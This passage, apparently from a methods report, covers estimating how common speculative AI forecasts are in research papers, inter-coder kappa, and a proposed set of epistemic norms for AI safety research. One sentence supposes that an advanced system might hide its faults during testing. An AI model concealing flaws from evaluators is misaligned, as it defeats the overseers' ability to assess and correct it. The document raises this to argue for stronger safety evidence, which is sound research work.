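The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the error rates are known. If the specificity were 96%, the same 474 papers would imply a true share of 0.9%, and if it were 98%, 3.1%. Estimating a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 hand-read papers that contain no claim. But reading 1,100 random papers by hand would measure the 2% share directly to within about 0.8 points, which is slightly more precise than the corrected classifier estimate.

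A classifier is more useful for deciding what to read. People would check the 474 flagged papers, discard the 294 flagged by mistake, and read a random sample of the other 9,526 to estimate how many claims the classifier missed. That sample would have to be large, because only about one in 480 unflagged papers contains a claim.

Comparisons between groups need even more care. Papers on language models probably contain more phrases that sound like forecasts, and they more often have company authors. Suppose the true share is 2% both in papers with company ties and in those without, but the classifier's specificity is only 94% for papers with ties. It would flag 7.7% of the papers with ties and 4.7% of the rest, and an analyst who overlooked the difference in specificity would wrongly conclude that companies encourage speculation.

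### How many papers to read

To find out whether 5% of untied papers and 8% of tied papers contain speculative claims, researchers need a fairly large sample. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of announcing one if it doesn't. The approximate number of papers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055.

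The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The two products in the middle measure the random variation in each group. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 6% takes about 8,100 papers per group by the same formula, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

At 20 minutes a paper, two people who both read all 2,110 papers would need about 700 hours each. They would find claims in roughly 53 untied papers and 84 tied ones, which would be enough to compare how common the claims are but not much else. For example, if about half the traced claims had lost their caution, the study could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it were around 25 percentage points or more. A team mainly interested in lost caution should therefore start by searching for papers that contain claims, and accept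 that its sample can't show how common such claims are.

The formula treats each paper as independent, but papers from the same laboratory may share an introduction. Researchers should therefore either sample one paper per laboratory or account for the similarity in their analysis.

Two readers will sometimes code the same sentence differently, and the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each of them finds a speculative claim in five of 100 papers, but they agree on only two of the five. They also agree that 92 papers have no claim, so their total agreement is 94%. Even two people handing out five positive codes at random would agree about 90.5% of the time, because nearly all papers are negative. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

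κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.37, the readers should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the instructions and try again on new papers before starting the main study. They should report kappa separately for finding claims, coding them and judging lost caution, since the last is probably the hardest. They should also work from copies without authors' names or employers, because a reader who expects hype from Google may otherwise find more of it in Google's papers.

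### Proposed standards of evidence

Better rules for authors could reduce the need for tracing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University published in July 2026, proposes eight principles for research on AI safety. Authors should match the strength of a claim to the evidence for it (principle 3) and label conjecture clearly (principle 8). Other principles would require them to release data and code, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and arrange at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim.

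Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter rules than other AI research because it tries to show that something will never happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still cause a disaster in the other 0.1%, and an advanced system might hide its faults during testing. He therefore wants researchers to provide more evidence when the possible failure is more severe. He cites aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours only as an analogy, because nobody has comparable data for AI.

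A reader scores each principle as absent (0), partial (1) or met (2), and gives the lower score when in doubt. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scores had a kappa of 0.79, so people can apply the rules fairly consistently. This doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right.

Navaie also coded ten alignment papers by himself as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main result. With ten papers, the 95% interval for the share that did is 0% to 28%.

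The zero is limited evidence against the papers, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of a result that nobody has seen yet. The measure would work better on papers that are a few years old. The pilot also has no comparison group, and ordinary machine learning papers might have scored zero too. Navaie says that the pilot is only indicative and that a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

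He anticipates several objections to the code itself. No finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, because people can use it in unlimited ways. He accepts this and claims only that the code would make research easier to check. Publishing everything could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so he allows authors to withhold material if they list what is missing and explain why. Researchers who adopt the rules first would also lose time to competitors who don't, so he wants institutions to help introduce the rules.

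Another problem is that the strictest rules apply to claims of safety. Navaie wants readers to treat every statement that a system is safe as though it were false, but doesn't apply the same presumption to statements that AGI is near and dangerous. Under these rules, weak warnings would pass more easily than weak reassurances. Reviewers would prevent this by applying the principle of matching claims to evidence equally to both.

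Hostile replication could also increase dependence on companies. Few universities could repeat an experiment on a large model, so companies might end up checking one another's work or lending machines to outside researchers who check it. Researchers who expect AGI within two years would probably object to the delay, as they already do with peer review.

A conference could start with a much smaller rule. It could ask authors to mark any forecast about future AI as a forecast and to cite the source that first supported it, instead of the latest paper to repeat it. This would take only a few minutes for most papers. If the organisers gave the instruction to a random half of authors, researchers could use the tracing procedure to test whether it made a difference.
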